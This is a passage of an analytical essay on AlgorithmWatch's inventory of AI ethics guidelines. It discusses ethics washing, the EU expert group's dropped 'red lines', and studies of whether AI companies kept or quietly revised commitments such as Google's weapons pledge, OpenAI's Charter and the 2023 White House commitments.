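Gutierrez and Marchant's database covers 2001 to 2019, and the inventory also mainly covers the years before 2020. Corrêa and colleagues deposited their dataset in a public archive, where others can extend it.

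For current material, researchers can use the OECD's database of AI policies, UNESCO's observatory on AI ethics and governance, and AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. In June 2025 the Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps*, a study of global disparities in AI policy, introduced the AI Governance Ecosystem Database. These collections are better for following what governments do, including legislation. The inventory is still useful for finding principles from companies, trade unions and campaign groups in the late 2010s, and documents that a policy database is unlikely to include, such as a data scientists' oath. Its attempt to sort entries by enforceability is also useful.

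The European Union's rules show why researchers may need both kinds of collection. The European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019, and Coghlan and colleagues describe them as an important precursor to the EU's AI Act of 2024. A voluntary code of practice followed in 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. The inventory can cover only the 2019 guidelines.

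## What the inventory contributed to the debate on ethics washing

Ethics washing means using the language or institutions of ethics to look responsible or to fend off regulation, without a matching change in conduct. Critics were already applying the term, which comes from "greenwashing", to AI guidelines when AlgorithmWatch opened the inventory in April 2019. The inventory gave them a rough count of enforceable guidelines, and AlgorithmWatch added its own argument about what the low count meant.

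### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Bietti (2020) argues that technology companies use the word "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation. She is just as critical of a reaction she calls ethics bashing, in which people equate ethics with the boards, stakeholder groups and self-governance schemes that companies set up, and so dismiss moral philosophy too. They see philosophy as a cover for bad behaviour, a rival to political organising, or ivory-tower theory. Bietti answers that moral philosophy is a method of inquiry that people can use to question any arrangement, including self-regulation by companies.

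Gießler and Haas discuss Bietti's paper in their background essay for AlgorithmWatch. They describe ethics bashing as the view that philosophy is too abstract and gets in the way of political regulation, and they conclude that people in technology no longer take the word "ethics" seriously. They leave out Bietti's point about equating ethics with company schemes, which is the most relevant to their own project. The inventory could easily encourage people to equate the two, because it lists several kinds of policy document under the title "AI ethics", although the essay does distinguish guidelines from academic ethics.

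The term "ethics washing" is still in use. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) writes that most people now know it and warns that criticism of AI can obscure people's own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

### The EU guidelines and the missing "red lines"

The best-known accusation of ethics washing in 2019 concerned the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a group of 52 experts wrote over nine months. AlgorithmWatch published a translation of Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, a report on how the group wrote the guidelines, with a link to the inventory at the top.

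According to Klöver and Fanta, 23 of the experts came from companies, or 26 counting lobby associations, while only four were specialists in ethics. The group had asked the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide the fact that they are AI. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines". The final text contains neither that term nor "non-negotiable", and refers to "concerns" and "tensions" that developers should weigh up.

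This account comes from members who lost the argument. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC named the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope as the main opponent of the red lines, and the lobbyist declined to comment. At least one cut came from academics rather than industry. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if it kept a section Metzinger wanted on long-term risks such as artificial consciousness.

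Metzinger (2019), in slides published by the European Parliament, defined ethics washing as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Because this definition depends on purpose, a company could be ethics washing even if it followed its own principles faithfully. In the extracts from his newspaper article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger calls the European Commission's guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with him on passages that the group drafting the guidelines did not use, agreed with both judgements in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

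The guidelines did not replace regulation, since the EU passed its AI Act in 2024. The digital rights group Access Now had argued that they would make binding rules easier to write, because the expert group had derived its principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The charge that the guidelines delayed regulation is stronger, as Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group stopped discussing laws in November 2018 for fear of finishing the guidelines late.

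### AlgorithmWatch's argument, step by step

AlgorithmWatch made its case against guidelines in two short texts. The first three steps below come from the introduction to the first version of the inventory, published in 2019, and the fourth comes from Haas and Gießler's relaunch article of April 2020.

1. Most guidelines have no enforcement mechanism.
2. If an organisation commits itself to guidelines and sets up no mechanism, outsiders may assume that the commitment is "mere window-dressing".
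3. The burden of proof is therefore on the organisation to show that it is willing to follow its own rules.
4. Guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce may do more harm than having none.

The lack of enforcement mechanisms is well documented, at least as far as outsiders can see. But most of the inventory's entries are recommendations to others, and AlgorithmWatch limited its presumption to organisations that "commit to ethics guidelines", so it properly applies only to the 44 voluntary commitments. Ten of the more than 160 documents are enforceable, but using that figure to suggest that the rest are window-dressing goes further than AlgorithmWatch did.

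Even for the 44, a missing mechanism is weak evidence of insincerity, since the inventory, like Thiel's count, covers only what issuers have published. Having a mechanism is also weak evidence of sincerity, since Google's short-lived advisory council received a "binding" label without ever hearing a complaint. The inventory records procedures, while "window-dressing" and "virtue signalling", another phrase from the 2019 text, are claims about motives.

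The argument works better as a rule for dealing with uncertainty. Outsiders cannot observe what a company does internally, and the company can usually provide some evidence easily, so it is reasonable to ask the company for proof. But AlgorithmWatch did not say what proof would be enough, and the inventory has no field where an issuer could supply it. A company with a good record but no complaints procedure looks the same in the database as one that copied its principles from a competitor.

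The claim that guidelines may be worse than none is the weakest step in the argument. Haas and Gießler raise it only as a question and offer no evidence for an answer. It would be true only if guidelines displaced something better, for example by persuading legislators that no law is needed. The interrupted talks in Brussels are one small example. AlgorithmWatch wrote in 2019, however, that a public vow is "not meaningless", because employees, campaigners and academics can hold the organisation to it. Gießler and Haas also argue in their background essay that guidelines influence research and shape what people expect of technology. They cite algorithmic bias, which companies and institutions now discuss almost by default when they introduce an AI system. The example is plausible, but they do not show that guidelines were the cause.

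AlgorithmWatch's own texts contain the main objections to its harshest claims. The position left after those objections is that nobody should take a commitment on trust. This is sensible, but more modest than "paper tigers", the phrase in the title of the relaunch article.

### How researchers used the count

Cole and colleagues cite Thiel's evaluation for the claim that most guidelines are non-binding and that organisations opt in to them. From this they infer that companies can congratulate themselves on their good intentions without changing what they do, and that researchers should move from principles to processes that ensure compliance. They also draft standards for the use of AI at work, a subject they say most guidelines barely mention. This part of their case would be weaker if the count were badly wrong, but they have other grounds, including the failure of most guidelines to treat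 workers as people with a stake in AI.

Other writers cite the inventory in passing:

- McMillan and Brown (2019), in *Against Ethical AI*, include it among 16 references. Their starting point is the EU guidelines and the reactions to them, and they argue that industry and academia are both sometimes complicit in ethics washing. They published in November 2019, before AlgorithmWatch had the figure of ten.
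- AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us*, a web page for general readers, uses the total of over 160 to show how many guidelines there are.
- Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena (2024), in *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, give the figure of ten out of more than 160 once, in their introduction, to support the statement that guidelines largely lack enforcement.

Kijewski and colleagues' evidence concerns a later stage of the problem, the tools meant to turn ethical AI principles into practice. They examined 17 review articles about such tools, including checklists, toolkits and audit methods, with a focus on health. Only three of the articles reported who had made the tools. The most common obstacle to using the tools was the skill and effort they required, and there was also a lack of ways to measure whether they worked. A company could therefore adopt a tool as easily as a set of principles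 and still achieve little.

The count has played a fairly small role as evidence. Writers mostly cite it in introductions, to establish quickly that guidelines lack enforcement mechanisms before moving on to something else.

### Did companies act on their principles?

Paul de Laat, a researcher at the University of Groningen and one of the contributors AlgorithmWatch thanks by name, studied what companies did after publishing principles. For his article *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (2021), in *Philosophy & Technology*, he drew a sample from several lists, including the inventory. He kept only companies that developed AI themselves, which left 18. He added one from his own web search and five from the membership of the Partnership on AI, for a total of 24. He then searched the web for signs that the companies had put their principles into practice, and for their views on regulation.

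He concluded that about three of the largest had taken valuable steps, mainly by developing and open-sourcing software tools, and were not merely ethics washing. About ten of the 24 had publicly called for government regulation of AI, mostly limited to high-risk uses.

The result counts against presuming that every company's commitments are window-dressing, but it is not very reassuring, since it rests on only three of the 24 companies. De Laat relied on public material in English, so he may have missed work at the other 21. Releasing a free tool for detecting bias also doesn't prove that a company ever held back a biased product. And support for moderate regulation is compatible with ethics washing as some critics understand it. AI Myths quotes Rodrigo Ochigame's argument that the industry opposes only restrictive laws and can accept rules that do not seriously affect its profits.

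Munn (2023) makes a broader criticism in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, arguing that AI principles fail for three reasons. They are meaningless, because people disagree about what words like "fairness" require. They are isolated, because the industry and the education of its engineers largely ignore ethics. And they are toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. Munn concludes that the "deluge" of principles is "largely useless". AlgorithmWatch's count supports only his point about the lack of consequences.

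Björn Lundgren replied that Munn had picked weak examples and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. AI guidelines were only a few years old, and he thought their methods were still immature. Some already went well beyond slogans, and he cited one set with more than 70 specific requirements, such as a precise description of who is responsible for users' privacy. Developers can tell whether they have met such a requirement, even though it does not settle what privacy is. Lundgren accepted that guidelines are toothless on their own but denied that this is a fault in them, because others can add enforcement. For example, companies could make legally binding statements that they follow a guideline, or certify themselves as they do for the CE mark on products sold in Europe.

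Lundgren is right that vagueness can be fixed, and his examples refute the claim that guidelines must be useless, but they don't show that many issuers have fixed it. The CE mark is also a less useful comparison than it seems, because manufacturers who misuse it are breaking the law. It shows how well self-certification can work when a state enforces it, which is close to what critics of voluntary guidelines were asking for.

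### What became of two listed commitments

The inventory records each commitment as it stood when AlgorithmWatch classified it. Two of the best-known voluntary commitments on the list have since had very different histories.

Google published its AI principles in 2018 after an outcry over Project Maven, its contract with the US Department of Defense. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the company did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems. It removed the promise on 4 February 2025. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, used screenshots to identify the deleted passage as the section headed "AI applications we will not pursue".

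In the new text's section on responsible development, Google promises to apply "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention the old promises. In the post, two Google executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together.

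Google's removal of its 2018 promise is a good test of AlgorithmWatch's point that outsiders can use a public vow. The promise was specific enough for journalists to see exactly what had been removed, and for US Senator Edward Markey to object to the announcement's vague language in a letter to Google, published on his office's website. But no one outside the company could keep the promise in force, because Google could escape it without breaking it by editing the page.

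OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises that if another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. On 26 April 2026 the company's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new set of five principles that omits this promise. Altman writes that OpenAI expects to work with governments and other developers at times to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

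It is less clear than that. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the promise intact, and Altman neither mentions the Charter nor withdraws it. His silence is awkward because he promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's principles change. Outsiders could never easily have caught OpenAI breaking this promise anyway, because the company left itself to judge which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were, and put off the details to "case-by-case agreements".

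Quiet revision is common in newer documents too. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of the safety frameworks in which AI developers set out how they will test for and respond to catastrophic risks. In their own accounts of the revisions, developers did not clearly disclose 64 per cent of the material changes, or 30 per cent if mentioning the general kind of commitment affected counts as disclosure. Seventy-five per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were more likely to leave these undisclosed than changes that strengthened one (70 per cent against 52). The exact percentages deserve some caution because an AI model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently.

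The Future of Life Institute also concluded in 2026 that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the institute's index, a C+.

### Measuring whether companies keep their word

Few researchers have measured failures to keep commitments, as distinct from changes to the commitments themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their safety frameworks are still limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

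The most detailed attempt concerns an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments on AI that 16 companies signed in 2023 and 2024 at the request of the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave. For each indicator, the team looked for evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

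The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed ten months or more after the others, the lowest, at 13 per cent. The results varied a great deal by topic:

| What the companies had promised | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | All 16 companies |
| Mark or trace AI-generated audio and images | 92% average score |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% average score |
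| Protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | 17% average score |
| Share information with government | 2 companies |
| Help citizens understand the technology | No company |

Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting weights as 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent later in the paper. Only the lower figure can be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two thirds, so the average cannot exceed 21 per cent.

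The overall 53 per cent only approximates the share of promises kept. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company might have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Conversely, companies that made no audio or image models received the full score for marking such content. The two scorers also initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, largely because it was unclear what some promises required, which lends some support to Munn's complaint about meaningless principles.

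These commitments are too recent for the inventory, but they would fit its definition of a voluntary commitment, since the White House attached no penalties to them. The scores suggest that "mere window-dressing" is too harsh a presumption for many such promises, especially those of the largest developers. They also suggest that companies did best where they had commercial reasons to act anyway, as with advertising what their models can do. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed the companies' behaviour. They recommend that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment, which would be one way to meet the burden of proof AlgorithmWatch described in 2019.
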